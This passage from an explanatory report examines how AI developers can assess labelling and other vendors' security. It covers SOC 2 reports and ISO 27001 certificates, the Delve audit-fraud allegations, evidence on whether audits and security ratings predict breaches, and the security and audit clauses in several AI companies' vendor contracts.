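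A certification body audits the system in two stages. It first reviews the documents and the company's readiness, then checks that people follow the system. The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which samples parts of the system, and do a fuller audit before renewing the certificate.

Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States, check that certification bodies are competent and impartial. A company can issue ISO 27001 certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should check who accredited the issuer. The buyer should also confirm with the issuer that the certificate is still valid.

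| | SOC 2 Type II report | ISO 27001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | In the auditor's opinion, the description was fair, and the controls were suitably designed and worked well enough to meet the chosen criteria | The certification body found that the management system, within its stated scope, meets the standard's requirements |
| Time covered | A stated period in the past | Usually three years from certification, subject to surveillance audits |
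| Who signs | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body, which may or may not have accreditation |
| What the buyer sees | The controls, the tests and the exceptions | The scope, sites and dates, but usually no test results |

The two differ in how they treat a known weakness, such as a vendor's inability to yet record what its freelancers copy from their screens. Under ISO 27001, the vendor can assess that risk, have a manager formally accept it and plan a repair while keeping its certificate. The standard requires the vendor to manage risks by its own criteria, which may be more relaxed than a developer's. In a SOC 2 Type II examination, the auditor would have to decide whether the vendor's other controls are enough to meet the SOC 2 criteria. Neither document rules out a past or future breach.

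### A clean report on the wrong system

Suppose a labelling vendor gives an AI developer a Type II report with no exceptions. The vendor runs a portal where experts apply for work and get paid. The experts label data in a separate workspace, which uses another company's annotation software and holds the developer's instructions and model answers. The auditor examined only the portal. Everything in the report is true, but an attentive reader could tell from several parts of it that it does not cover the developer's data.

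| Part of the report | What it contains | What the developer should notice |
|---|---|---|
| First paragraph of the opinion | The "Expert Portal" system, January to June 2026 | The opinion covers one named system |
| Management's assertion | The same system name and dates | The vendor makes no claim about the workspace either |
| System description | A web application, a payments database and the staff who run them | Neither the workspace nor any store of task data appears |
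| Excluded providers | One cloud company | The maker of the annotation software is missing, although it handles the developer's data |
| Criteria | Security only | The auditor did not examine confidentiality |
| Tests | A sample of accounts belonging to portal administrators | Nobody tested the accounts with which experts open tasks |

The list of excluded providers is easy to misread because a vendor must disclose any provider it carves out of the system it describes, but does not have to mention systems outside that description. The developer will therefore not find a statement that the workspace is missing.

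The developer has to list every place its data will go and look for each one in the report's system description. If a workspace is missing, the developer can ask the vendor to include it in the next examination, but a Type II report covering it could take many months. Until then, the developer needs other evidence about the workspace or should keep its data out of it.

Even a report on the right system may leave out what an AI developer most wants to know. None of the five categories that Pawlicki listed in April 2026 is specific to AI. The existing criteria can apply to AI tools, and a vendor can describe controls on them for its auditor to test. But no separate criterion covers whether a labelling firm uses one client's data to train a model for another, or whether experts paste confidential tasks into a chatbot to finish faster. Two vendors could handle these matters in opposite ways and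 both receive clean opinions. ISO's separate standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organization governs its AI generally, so it does not determine what happens to one developer's data.

### The Delve case

SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates are reliable evidence only if the auditor did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up that prepares companies for these audits, of helping hundreds of customers get reports without real audits. Delve had quickly reached a $300 million valuation, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that a co-founder had claimed more than 1,000 customers in January. Delve promised to use AI agents to cut months of preparation to days. It was not an accounting firm, so outside auditors had to sign the SOC 2 reports.

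The accusers worked for Delve's customers. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) wrote that Delve had left confidential audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet, and that several customers compared their experiences after learning of the leak from an anonymous email. Some of the allegations are based on what they saw as users. They wrote that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place and gave every customer the same ten risks for its risk assessment. They also wrote that a public page advertising their company's security went live before they had done any compliance work, and that it listed tests they never carried out. By their account, Delve cut its price for SOC 2 from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sales process and included ISO 27001 and a penetration test.

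The more serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance and that audit firms signed them without checking the evidence. DeepDelver alleged that over 99% of Delve's customers in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, Accorp or Gradient, and called the auditors "certification mills" that operated from India through US shell companies. After the leak, Delve reportedly moved its ISO 27001 work to another firm, Glocert.

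According to the accusers' analysis, as reported in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical language, including the same grammatical errors. The accusers also said that the auditor's conclusions were word-for-word identical in all 259 Type II reports, including a sentence with a missing word. In that sentence, as quoted in WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, the auditor recorded that there had been no security incidents.

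Identical wording in the opinion is weak evidence of fraud because accountants follow standard forms there, but it is much stronger evidence in the test results, which should differ between companies. It is unremarkable for any one company to report no incidents. But if each of the 259 companies had an independent 2% chance of an incident during its audit period, the chance that none had one would be about 0.5% (0.98²⁵⁹). Companies that keep no record of incidents would also report none, though an auditor should have noticed the missing records.

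Delve denied the allegations. According to IANS, the company says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, that customers can choose their own auditors, and that the supposedly fabricated evidence consisted of standard templates. "We have never signed an audit report," Delve wrote in a blog post quoted by Infinity Compliance (2026). Delve later apologized to customers, offered them free repeat audits with a new network of auditors, and blamed the leak on someone who had bought its service under false pretences.

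Both sides could be right about who signed. The dispute is about whether the auditors designed and ran their own tests before signing. Infinity Compliance describes the leaked documents as drafts, and a draft full of standard text could still lead to a proper audit. The auditors' working papers would show who tested what and when, but the spreadsheet alone cannot. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, May 2026) described the allegations as unproven. That caution is more credible because Clarence Chio runs a company that sells vendor-risk software and so gains from doubts about SOC 2.

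LiteLLM, which makes software that connects other companies' programs to AI models, had obtained two security certifications through Delve, according to TechCrunch coverage collected in Toolradar's *LiteLLM in the Media*. In the same month as the allegations, attackers put credential-stealing malware into LiteLLM's software, which led to the breach at Mercor. On March 30 LiteLLM announced that it would seek SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 again using Vanta, a competitor of Delve. The public evidence does not establish that the audit was to blame for the attack. Auditors sample how a company has controlled past software changes and do not inspect every release, so even a thorough audit might have missed the weakness.

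Within weeks, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator parted ways with Delve, and the investor Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment before restoring the main one, according to UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. People whose data leaked from Mercor sued, and one of their suits named Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants alongside Mercor. WeMoral dates a class action against Delve in a California federal court to April 21. These accounts include no finding against Delve in either suit, and WeMoral's timeline includes no action by a regulator. Delve's customers may also face consequences, since Chio notes that at least one public company had reportedly advertised in its filings with the US securities regulator a SOC 2 report obtained through Delve.

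The AICPA responded in May by telling the accountants who review other firms' work to look for SOC 2 engagements with unreasonable timelines or identical tests. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that an engagement fails to meet professional standards if the auditor did not adapt it to the client's risks, which can result in identical reports, risk assessments and sample sizes. Reviewers can therefore act against copied audits without proving that anyone intended fraud. The guidance concerns auditors in general and is not a finding about Delve or the audit firms that DeepDelver named.

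### Who pays the auditor

A vendor chooses its auditor, pays the fee and wants a clean opinion quickly, often because a sale depends on it. The developer relying on the report has no say in the choice of auditor. If buyers accept any SOC 2 report, a strict auditor means more expense and work for the vendor with no added commercial benefit, so the market favours lenient auditors.

Companies that sell compliance software can strengthen this pressure. Journal of Accountancy reports that some refer clients to networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and advertise reports within weeks or even hours. An auditor that displeases the software company may lose a steady supply of clients rather than a single fee. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* identifies undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to auditors' independence in these arrangements. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*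 warns auditors about contracts that restrict their access to evidence, control over scope and timing, or freedom to report deficiencies. KPMG sells audits, and the AICPA publishes the journal on behalf of accountants who compete with the cheap providers, so both have an interest in making these warnings. Pawlicki says that most firms use the software properly.

The profession's main check is peer review, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of an auditor's work, normally every three years. A reviewer who opens one SOC 2 file is unlikely to notice that its contents are copied, because the copying shows only in comparison with another file. The AICPA now suggests that reviewers who see warning signs select several engagements, often about five, from different partners. A larger sample also makes reviewers more likely to find ordinary poor work. If one in five of a firm's audits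 is deficient, choosing five files at random instead of one raises the chance of including a deficient audit from 20% to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

However, a firm could sign hundreds of reports between peer reviews, and a bad review usually leads to corrective work. Peer review also misses firms that never enrol. Pawlicki notes that accountants who avoid it, or unlicensed people who pose as accountants, break state law by signing fraudulent reports, but a state board would have to learn of them before it could act.

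Lawsuits are slower still. Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) reports that class actions against accounting firms are typically difficult to bring. In one that succeeded, Deloitte agreed to pay $34 million after a six-year fight over its audits for an abandoned nuclear plant. That case concerned financial audits, and shareholders who sue over those can point to a fall in their share price. A developer suing over a SOC 2 report would have to show that it was entitled to rely on the report, that the auditor was careless, and that this carelessness led to the loss of its data. Many vendors' auditors are also too small to cover the losses from a major leak.

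The buyer's best protection is probably to check the auditor before accepting the report. The buyer can look up the firm's licence and peer review results, and ask how many clients the firm audits and whether it has a business relationship with the vendor's software provider. IANS also recommends confirming that the auditors designed their own tests. A large AI developer may hold several reports by the same firm, so it can also compare them. Terry O'Brien, who works for the audit company Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that in template reports only the client's logo changes. A language model could compare every pair of reports in a developer's files in minutes, which would have exposed this kind of copying without a leak.

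### Whether attestations predict breaches

An honest audit is more useful to a buyer if the companies that do well in it go on to have fewer breaches. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) tested a related question with data on US public companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to report on the company's internal controls over financial reporting and, for many companies, requires an external auditor to give an opinion on them, so researchers can compare management's assessment with the auditor's.

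Westland combined reports from 3,398 listed companies with 388 publicly reported breaches between 2005 and 2015. Of those breaches, 213 happened at 184 of the listed companies. Westland concluded that auditors' findings were more informative about breaches than management's, and also cited earlier research in which 90% of companies whose auditors found ineffective controls had reported effective controls for the same period. These results support paying for an outside opinion. However, management's reports and auditors' fees explained about 90% of the variation in the auditors' year-by-year conclusions, so the auditors often agreed with management.

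The evidence on breaches is much weaker. For hacking and malware, the kind of breach that most concerns an AI developer, the model explained only 4% to 5% of the variation, and none of its estimates was statistically significant. The clearest result was for payment-card fraud, but the data contained only 12 cases. The analysis of breach types also included only companies that had suffered a breach, so it could not show why other companies had not been breached.

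Westland's headline estimate, that a negative auditor's opinion goes with 8.5% more frequent breaches, is unreliable. It is not statistically significant (t = −1.46), and the model behind it explained 0.66% of the variation in the time between breaches, which the paper's text misreports as "around 2/3". The direction of the association is also in doubt, because the regression links an opinion that controls were effective to 175 fewer days until the next breach, while the table of policy recommendations reports 175 more days.

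The study therefore gives some reason to trust auditors over management, but almost no reason to think either can predict hacking. It provides little direct evidence about SOC 2, because Sarbanes-Oxley auditors look for weaknesses that could distort a company's accounts, whereas SOC 2 auditors examine the controls that protect customers' data. SOC 2 findings could therefore be more closely related to breaches.

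A direct test would follow vendors with and without a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate and count their later breaches. If certified vendors had a 1% chance of a breach each year and others had 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 vendors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. A simple comparison could also make certified vendors look worse than they are, because vendors seek certification to win large customers, whose data attracts more attackers.

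Almost every serious vendor may have a report, so a buyer would learn more from comparing vendors by what their auditors found than from comparing those with and without one. Researchers would need each report's scope and exceptions as well as the auditor's opinion, but SOC 2 reports are confidential and companies often don't disclose breaches. Cyber insurers are better placed to make this comparison because they can ask applicants for the reports and they see later claims.

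## Security ratings and how well they predict breaches

A buyer can look up a vendor's security rating without sending a questionnaire or waiting for an auditor. *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology* (Sohval, 2024) explains how SecurityScorecard, one of the companies that sell ratings, updates its scores daily for more than a million organizations. An insurance broker has compared security ratings with later claims. Companies with low ratings have more incidents, but most low-rated companies still go a year without one, which limits what a buyer can conclude from the score.

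### From internet addresses to a score

The rating company first works out which internet addresses belong to the vendor. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) describes how Bitsight, another rating company, did this in 2015. A researcher found an organization's main website, identified its subsidiaries from press reports and financial filings, and searched internet registries and routing records for their addresses. A second researcher checked the result. By then, Bitsight had mapped 1.8 billion addresses, or 42% of those in the older of the internet's two addressing systems.

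The company then looks for several kinds of weakness at those addresses:

- **Open ports.** A port is a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections. Scanning software tries common ports and records which services answer. Edwards and colleagues classed a database open to the public as risky and an encrypted remote login as reasonable.
- **Unpatched software.** Servers often give their software version when they reply, and the rating company compares it with public lists of known flaws.
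- **Signs of infection.** Computers infected with some kinds of malware look for instructions at web domains that the malware generates. Researchers work out which domains will come next, register them and record which addresses make contact.

Finally, the ratings company weights its findings and combines them into a score. SecurityScorecard gives an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100 and an F for one below 60. SecurityScorecard (2024) set the weights by analysing which types of issue went with more than 15,000 publicly disclosed breaches. A weight therefore reflects how a type of issue correlates with breaches across many companies, which can differ from the damage an attacker could do with a particular flaw. Sohval's list gives a revoked website certificate a high breach risk and a critical unpatched flaw a low one. Signs that staff passwords have leaked do not affect the score. Findings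 also expire after a time, such as 90 days for a ransomware gang's announcement that it has attacked the rated company.

### What a scan misses

An external scan cannot show most of what an AI developer wants to know about a labelling firm, such as how the firm screens its freelancers or who inside it can open a client's files. If the work takes place in another company's annotation software, the firm's rating may not cover the relevant machines.

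Scans also miss attacks that begin by tricking a person or using a valid key. No scan would have predicted the phishing attack on Mixpanel, an analytics company, and the attacker who read Uber's data through Fireworks used the vendor's real credentials. A rating can still help predict such attacks if companies that neglect their servers also neglect staff training and key management. Researchers have tested this link statistically in several ways.

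### Ratings matched to insurance claims

Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022) is the most useful of these tests for a buyer. Bitsight supplied ratings for 365,000 organizations, and Marsh McLennan matched them to companies that had bought cyber insurance through it. The matched sample covered 12,000 organizations and almost 16,000 company-years (one company observed for one year). For each year from 2018 to 2021, Marsh McLennan took the ratings at the start of the year and counted the malicious attacks that led to an insurance notification or claim during that year. The incident rate was 2.35%, which implies about 375 incidents.

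Companies in the lowest band, with ratings from 300 to 500, were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as those rated 750 or more. The risk rose little until the rating fell below 700.

Bitsight publishes the study and sells the ratings, so it has an interest in the result. But Marsh McLennan did the analysis and did not give Bitsight access to the claims data. The study also used ratings from before the incidents, so the attacks could not have lowered them. The sample is a bigger limitation for an AI developer, because it includes only companies that bought insurance through one broker. The study also counts any reported attack on those companies, whether or not a customer lost data.

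The overall rating had only the fifth-strongest correlation with incidents among the measures tested. The strongest was how promptly a company patched its systems, followed by how current its desktop software was, signs of unwanted programs on its devices, and how current its mobile software was. Marsh McLennan explains that these four measures had little weight in the overall rating, and that Bitsight planned to use the study when it revised its formula. Current ratings may therefore predict incidents better than those in the study. A buyer can also check the vendor's patching record directly.

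### Why most low-rated vendors have no incident

A relative risk of 4.8 sounds alarming, but it says nothing about how common incidents are. The study's other figures are enough to set an upper limit. Let b be the annual incident rate in the best band, wᵢ the share of company-years in band i, and Rᵢ that band's relative risk. The overall rate is the weighted average of the rates in the bands:

2.35% = b × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₅R₅).

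Every relative risk is at least 1 and the shares add up to 1, so the sum in brackets is at least 1. The best band's rate is therefore at most 2.35%, and the worst band's is at most 4.8 times that, or about 11.3%.

| Bitsight rating | Relative risk | Highest possible annual rate | Companies per 100 with no reported incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 | 2.35% | At least 97 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 | 2.6% | At least 97 |
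| 650–700 | 1.5 | 3.5% | At least 96 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 | 7.5% | At least 92 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 | 11.3% | At least 88 |

The true rates would reach these limits only if nearly every company were in the best band. If the average relative risk were 1.5, the worst band's rate would be about 7.5%. Even at the limit of 11.3% a year, about 70 of 100 worst-rated companies would complete a three-year contract without a reported incident (0.887³). The calculation assumes the estimated relative risks are exact, and it covers only incidents that companies reported to Marsh McLennan. Other data also show low rates, though they count publicly reported breaches. *Beyond the click*, a 2025 study of hospital websites, found breaches in 3% of its hospital-years.

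Security ratings are useful for deciding which vendors to examine first. A developer with 50 vendors and time to examine ten closely should consider the vendors' ratings and what each vendor can access. If two vendors are otherwise equal, the developer should prefer the one with the better rating.

Rejecting a vendor for its rating alone is much harder to justify. If a buyer replaced 100 vendors from the worst band with 100 from the best, it would avoid about nine incidents a year at the limits above, rejecting at least 11 vendors for each incident avoided. Even this estimate assumes that the whole difference in risk comes from what the rating measures. Rejecting low-rated vendors would also leave most incidents unprevented if few vendors have low ratings. If 5% of companies were in the worst band, they would account for at most about 20% of incidents.

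A good rating also isn't enough to justify giving a vendor access to sensitive data or systems. A 2% annual chance of an incident may be tolerable for a vendor that holds support tickets but unacceptable for one that can use an unreleased model.

### What ratings add to size and industry

A buyer usually knows a vendor's industry and roughly how many people it employs, and both help to predict breaches. In *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*, Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022) tested how much security ratings add to those predictions. They used Bitsight data on 38,345 companies in healthcare, retail, and oil and gas, of which 3.29% had a publicly reported breach over three years. They trained three models on 70% of the companies, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

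They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen company with a breach than to a randomly chosen company without one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| What the model used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Industry and number of employees | 76.5% |
| The same, plus the company's security ratings | 77.8% |
| The same, plus features of its suppliers | 78.8% |

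Ratings therefore put slightly more than one extra pair in every hundred in the right order. The gain is statistically significant but small, and it disappeared among the companies the models ranked as riskiest, which a buyer would most want to identify. But the comparison may understate the value of ratings to a buyer choosing between similar vendors, because industry and size do little to distinguish two labelling firms with 200 employees each.

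The supplier features included suppliers' own ratings, their past breaches and the number of products a company bought from them. The paper's abstract reports a 2.3-point gain from these features, but 1.3 points of that came from adding the company's own ratings. The remaining 1-point gain supports asking vendors which suppliers they depend on. It does not show that attacks came through suppliers, because a company with many suppliers also tends to have more complicated systems of its own.

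In *SoK*, a 2021 review of cyber risk research, Woods and Böhme warn that simple statistical relationships between security and harm can be spurious, for example if the companies with the best security also attract the most attackers.

Edwards and colleagues found a much stronger relationship, but with a different outcome, the number of botnet infections per employee. A botnet is a network of infected computers under an attacker's control. Their model, which covered 36,982 organizations in 2015, explained 46% of the variation in infections. Most of that came from the use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose files often contain malware. File-sharing had a correlation of 0.73 with infections, while badly configured encryption, faulty certificates and risky services each had a correlation below 0.2.

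An infected laptop does not mean that data was stolen, and the paper made only a preliminary comparison with actual breaches. Bitsight also used the same map of addresses to link both infections and file-sharing to organizations. If it assigned an address to the wrong organization, it would misattribute both, which could make the correlation between them look stronger than it is.

### Small vendors and wrong addresses

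No global directory records who uses each internet address. *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) explains that registries often list only the internet provider, and that owners need not keep their entries current. Cloud companies also move addresses quickly between customers. A vendor's rating can therefore drop because of someone else's infected machine, while the vendor's own badly configured server can lower its cloud provider's rating or no one's.

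These errors matter most for young companies that rent all their infrastructure from a cloud provider, as many of an AI developer's vendors do. Such a vendor may have few internet addresses that can be identified as its own and scanned, so its score can depend on its website and email settings.

Sarabi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by examining websites instead of addresses. Their software visited each company's site and recorded its technologies, such as content-management systems, advertising trackers and protection against automated traffic. They trained a model to distinguish 1,748 organizations with reported incidents from 3,971 without, and it reached an AUC of 89.2%.

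That figure probably overstates how well the method would predict a vendor's future. The researchers visited the sites after the incidents, and a company may well change its website after an attack. Accuracy fell when they used archived pages from before the incidents, which they attribute to gaps in the archive. The two groups also came from different sources. One of the incident datasets included many schools and universities, and there a model given only each organization's industry reached 90.7%. Adding the website data raised that to 94.9%, so the technologies seem to carry some information beyond industry.

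Even a model this accurate would raise mostly false alarms. On the same dataset, the website model could catch 87.5% of organizations with incidents while wrongly flagging 20% of the others. Among 1,000 vendors with a 2.35% incident rate, it would flag about 21 that go on to have an incident and 195 that do not.

### Disagreement between providers

If ratings measured a company's security precisely, different providers would give it similar ratings. For *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* (2021), Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues asked ten providers to assess the researchers' own university, and four did so for free. FICO, Bitsight and RiskRecon rated the university as high risk, while ComplyScore gave it a much better score. ComplyScore normally relies on questionnaires, and its score came from only the first step of its assessment, so the agreement among the other three is more informative.

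The providers agreed less on the details. Bitsight reported that botnet infections and spam were highly likely, but RiskRecon gave the university a perfect 10 for signs of compromise, and ComplyScore found no infections in the previous 12 months. One university is too small a sample to show how often providers disagree, but this case shows that a buyer could get opposite answers about whether the same network was infected.

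Rating providers also disagree about which findings matter. SecurityScorecard lists slow patching of critical flaws as a low breach risk, whereas Marsh McLennan found that Bitsight's patching measure had the strongest link to incidents. The two findings are based on different patching measures and different breach data, so each could be right for its own data. One vendor's Bitsight score isn't comparable with another vendor's SecurityScorecard score.

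### Improving the score instead of security

Edwards and colleagues doubt that an expired certificate leads directly to an infection, and think the two occur together because both result from poor security management. If so, a vendor that renews its certificates to please customers will raise its score without improving its security management. As more vendors do this, scores become less informative about all of them.

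A vendor trying to raise its rating would need to know which repairs earn the most points, but rating companies keep their exact formulas secret. In *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026) built a model that estimates how much a repair would change a score. They trained it on 5,188 email configurations from one commercial rating platform, aiming to help organizations choose repairs without exposing the platform's formula. For 51 configurations without DMARC, a setting that helps other mail servers reject messages forged in a company's name, the model predicted that adding DMARC would raise the email score by an average of 9.7 points out of 100.

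The predictions were off by 8.2 points on average, so the model gives only a rough estimate for any one vendor. It was even less reliable for SPF, a related email setting, where the average error of 15 points was larger than the predicted gain. DMARC is worth having, but it doesn't stop a freelancer from copying a client's tasks. If a developer requires a minimum score, its vendors may fix their email settings first because that is the cheapest way to reach it.

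Hanad and colleagues also found that fewer checks tended to apply to low-scoring configurations. A low score may therefore be based on less evidence than a high one, so a buyer should ask how many addresses and checks went into it.

### The rating companies' case

Rating companies present their scores as measures of relative risk. Sohval compares them to credit ratings, where a poor rating means that a borrower is more likely to default, but not that it will. The base-rate calculation is compatible with the scores measuring relative risk. The comparison to credit ratings is weaker in another respect, because security ratings from different companies agree less than credit scores, which Keskin and colleagues note usually converge.

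SecurityScorecard's *Applying AI Driven Methodologies to Generate More Meaningful Cybersecurity Ratings* (2024) reports that companies rated F are 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as those rated A, after machine learning improved the correlation between ratings and breaches by 79%. If the company measured this on the same breaches it used to set the ratings' weights, the figure will be too high. Even if the figure is right, most F-rated companies would not have a breach in a given year. If 1% of A-rated companies had one, about 14% of F-rated companies would.

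SecurityScorecard recalibrates its weights every quarter, which partly addresses the concern that vendors will improve their scores without improving their security. If fixing certificates were no longer associated with fewer breaches, certificates should count for less in the score. But SecurityScorecard can make this correction only after enough breaches have become public, and many never do.

The ratings companies' best argument is speed. An auditor may examine a vendor once a year, while SecurityScorecard checks for exposed databases every day. If a scan finds one at a labelling firm, the developer can ask the firm the same day whether the database holds the developer's data and have it taken offline, regardless of how the finding affects the firm's score.

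## Security duties and the right to audit in vendor contracts

Questionnaires, audit reports and ratings give a buyer information about a vendor's security. A contract obliges the vendor to take specific security measures and gives the buyer a remedy if it doesn't. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (updated June 23, 2025) form part of its contracts with suppliers of goods, services or software. They protect any information a vendor receives or collects from OpenAI or on its behalf, so they cover marking instructions and model answers as well as personal data. A vendor with enough bargaining power may negotiate different terms.

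### Duties OpenAI can check and duties it must trust

OpenAI can check some duties against a record or test them itself, but most also depend partly on the vendor's word.

| Vendor's duty | What OpenAI can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Screen staff and verify their identity | Run its own security checks on them | That the vendor's screening was thorough |
| Give people only the access their jobs need, with multi-factor authentication | Ask for the access logs | That the vendor's quarterly access reviews are more than a formality |
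| Revoke credentials within one business day of a transfer or departure | Compare the logs with the dates people left | That the vendor's list of leavers is complete |
| Keep OpenAI's data separate from other customers' and out of test systems | Read an audit report that covers those systems | That nobody has copied the data elsewhere since |
| Have an independent auditor review security every year | Read a summary or the full report | That the auditor did the work properly |
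| Commission yearly penetration tests, if it provides online services | See proof of the tests and a summary of the findings | That the summary leaves out nothing important |
| Fix critical and high-severity flaws within 60 days | Ask when the vendor found and fixed each flaw | That the vendor disclosed every flaw and rated it honestly |

The duty to revoke credentials within one business day is one of the clearest, but it leaves gaps. If a vendor dismisses someone at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the account can stay open until 5 p.m. on Monday. The deadline runs from a "transfer or termination", which may never happen for a freelancer who stops accepting tasks. The quarterly access review should catch that account, though perhaps three months late. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026), a stricter set of terms for consultants and similar vendors, also requires vendors to report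 a departure within two hours if the person has access that OpenAI or its customer manages. OpenAI can then close the accounts it manages without relying on the vendor.

A vendor can miss the 60-day repair deadline if it promptly tells OpenAI what other protections it has and what risk remains. OpenAI also doesn't specify who decides how severe a flaw is, so a vendor could rate it as moderate and avoid the deadline. The 2026 terms allow 15 days for critical flaws, 30 for high-severity ones and 90 for moderate ones, and the vendor needs OpenAI's written approval to take longer.

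Some duties don't specify exactly what a vendor must do. OpenAI asks for "industry standard" practices in vetting staff, managing access and handling vulnerabilities, and for "commercially reasonable efforts" to answer its questionnaires. In a dispute, a court could hear evidence about what similar companies do, but expert-labelling firms are so new that they have few settled practices to compare, and the data may already have leaked. Precise duties go out of date, whereas a duty to follow industry standards can become stricter without anyone rewriting the contract. For example, the 2025 terms accept version 1.2 of TLS, a common protocol for encrypting data as it travels, while the 2026 terms require version 1.3.

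A precise duty can also be impractical. OpenAI requires physical security wherever its data "may be stored or accessed", including visitor escorts and round-the-clock video surveillance. Read literally, this covers freelancers' homes. A vendor that uses home workers would have to negotiate an exception or break the contract as soon as work began. If OpenAI tolerated the breach, the vendor might think it could ignore other duties too.

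### Terms at other developers

Google, Anthropic and Microsoft also publish security terms for vendors, but Meta does not appear to. Meta's *Data Security Requirements* are for developers whose apps use data from Meta's platform, not for companies that Meta hires.

Google's *Information Protection Addendum* (2024) has the most detailed rules on workplaces. They apply when a vendor's staff can see protected information on Google's systems and at least 15 of them work from the vendor's site. The vendor must post guards day and night and keep the work in a "clean room", where staff may not bring phones, cameras, bags or paper. This helps to prevent workers from photographing their screens, which software cannot stop. However, freelancers working from home may not count towards the 15, so the rules might not apply to a labelling firm that most needs them.

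Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) shares much of its security wording with Google's addendum, including the deadlines for patches and repairs, so a vendor that serves both companies can comply more easily. It also bars the vendor from enabling AI integrations or sharing Anthropic's confidential information with other language-model providers without consent. A freelancer who pasted a task into a rival's chatbot would put the vendor in breach of contract, but Anthropic might not detect the breach.

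Microsoft ties its vendor checks to purchasing. Under the *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), each vendor chooses a profile of the data it wants to handle and attests every year that it meets the profile's requirements. For riskier work, such as holding highly confidential data on its own systems, the vendor must also pay for an independent assessment or submit an accepted certificate. A Microsoft contract template (2024) requires vendors to take part in the program.

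Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) lists 63 requirements and instructs assessors to check whether the vendor's own answers are accurate. Most questionnaires lack this direct check on self-attestation. But the vendor chooses the assessor and must correct any failures before submitting the result. Microsoft therefore learns that the vendor passed, but may not learn what initially failed unless it asks for the assessor's testing records.

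| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix serious flaws | 60 days; 15 or 30 for professional services | One month for most patches; 90 days for material flaws | Same as Google | As soon as practicable |
| Regular outside checks | Yearly audit, plus penetration tests for online services | Yearly penetration test | Yearly penetration test | Independent assessment or certificate for riskier work |
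| Buyer's own checks | Review of records and facilities | Penetration tests, and a yearly audit where the vendor handles personal data | Examination of the finished work | Requests for evidence |
| Liability for security failures | Subject to any limits in the main agreement | Larger outsourcing vendors reimburse direct losses | No cap | Capped, with an exception for some claims about AI training |

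### Who may inspect what

Under section 20 of OpenAI's 2025 terms, OpenAI or an auditor it appoints may review a vendor's relevant "books, records, and facilities" to confirm that the vendor is meeting its security duties. This right lasts for the length of the agreement and one year afterwards. OpenAI must give reasonable notice, keep the review confidential and limit it to information OpenAI reasonably needs.

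The terms do not define reasonable notice. A vendor with two weeks' warning could close forgotten accounts before the auditor arrived, so an auditor should ask for logs from before the notice. Section 20 also doesn't clearly allow OpenAI to test the vendor's live systems. A visit to a labelling firm's office would reveal little about freelancers who work at home.

Section 20 does not specify who pays for an audit. OpenAI would presumably pay its own auditor and the vendor would pay for its staff's time, but a vendor facing a long inspection could dispute this. The parties can avoid the dispute by agreeing in advance that the buyer pays unless the auditor finds a serious violation.

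The extra year lets OpenAI check that a former vendor has deleted its data. But OpenAI's terms let the vendor keep backup copies until its own retention schedule requires deletion. If that schedule is longer than a year, OpenAI's right to inspect expires before the vendor has to delete the last copy.

Google's ordinary audits take place at most once a year, follow a plan agreed with the vendor beforehand and cover only the protection of personal data. For other confidential material, such as marking instructions, Google relies on a separate right of reasonable access to the vendor's staff, documents and infrastructure. It can also run its own penetration tests, and it may carry out random on-site inspections at the larger outsourcing vendors. Anthropic's "Records and Audit Rights" clause lets it examine only the finished work. It can request other information through its due diligence process,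 and the vendor must make good-faith efforts to comply with that process.

Developers don't publish how often they use these rights, but staffing suggests that inspections are rare. At the median workload in the RiskRecon survey, an employee has about 40 hours a year for each vendor. Two inspectors spending three eight-hour days at a vendor would use 48 hours before writing their report.

An audit right that a developer seldom uses can still deter violations, but only if the penalty is large. Suppose a developer inspects 5% of its vendors each year and an inspection finds a given violation 80% of the time. A vendor that breaks the rule has a 4% chance of being caught each year. To deter it, the penalty would have to be more than 25 times (1/0.04) what the vendor saves each year by breaking the rule.

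### Audit reports and shared inspections

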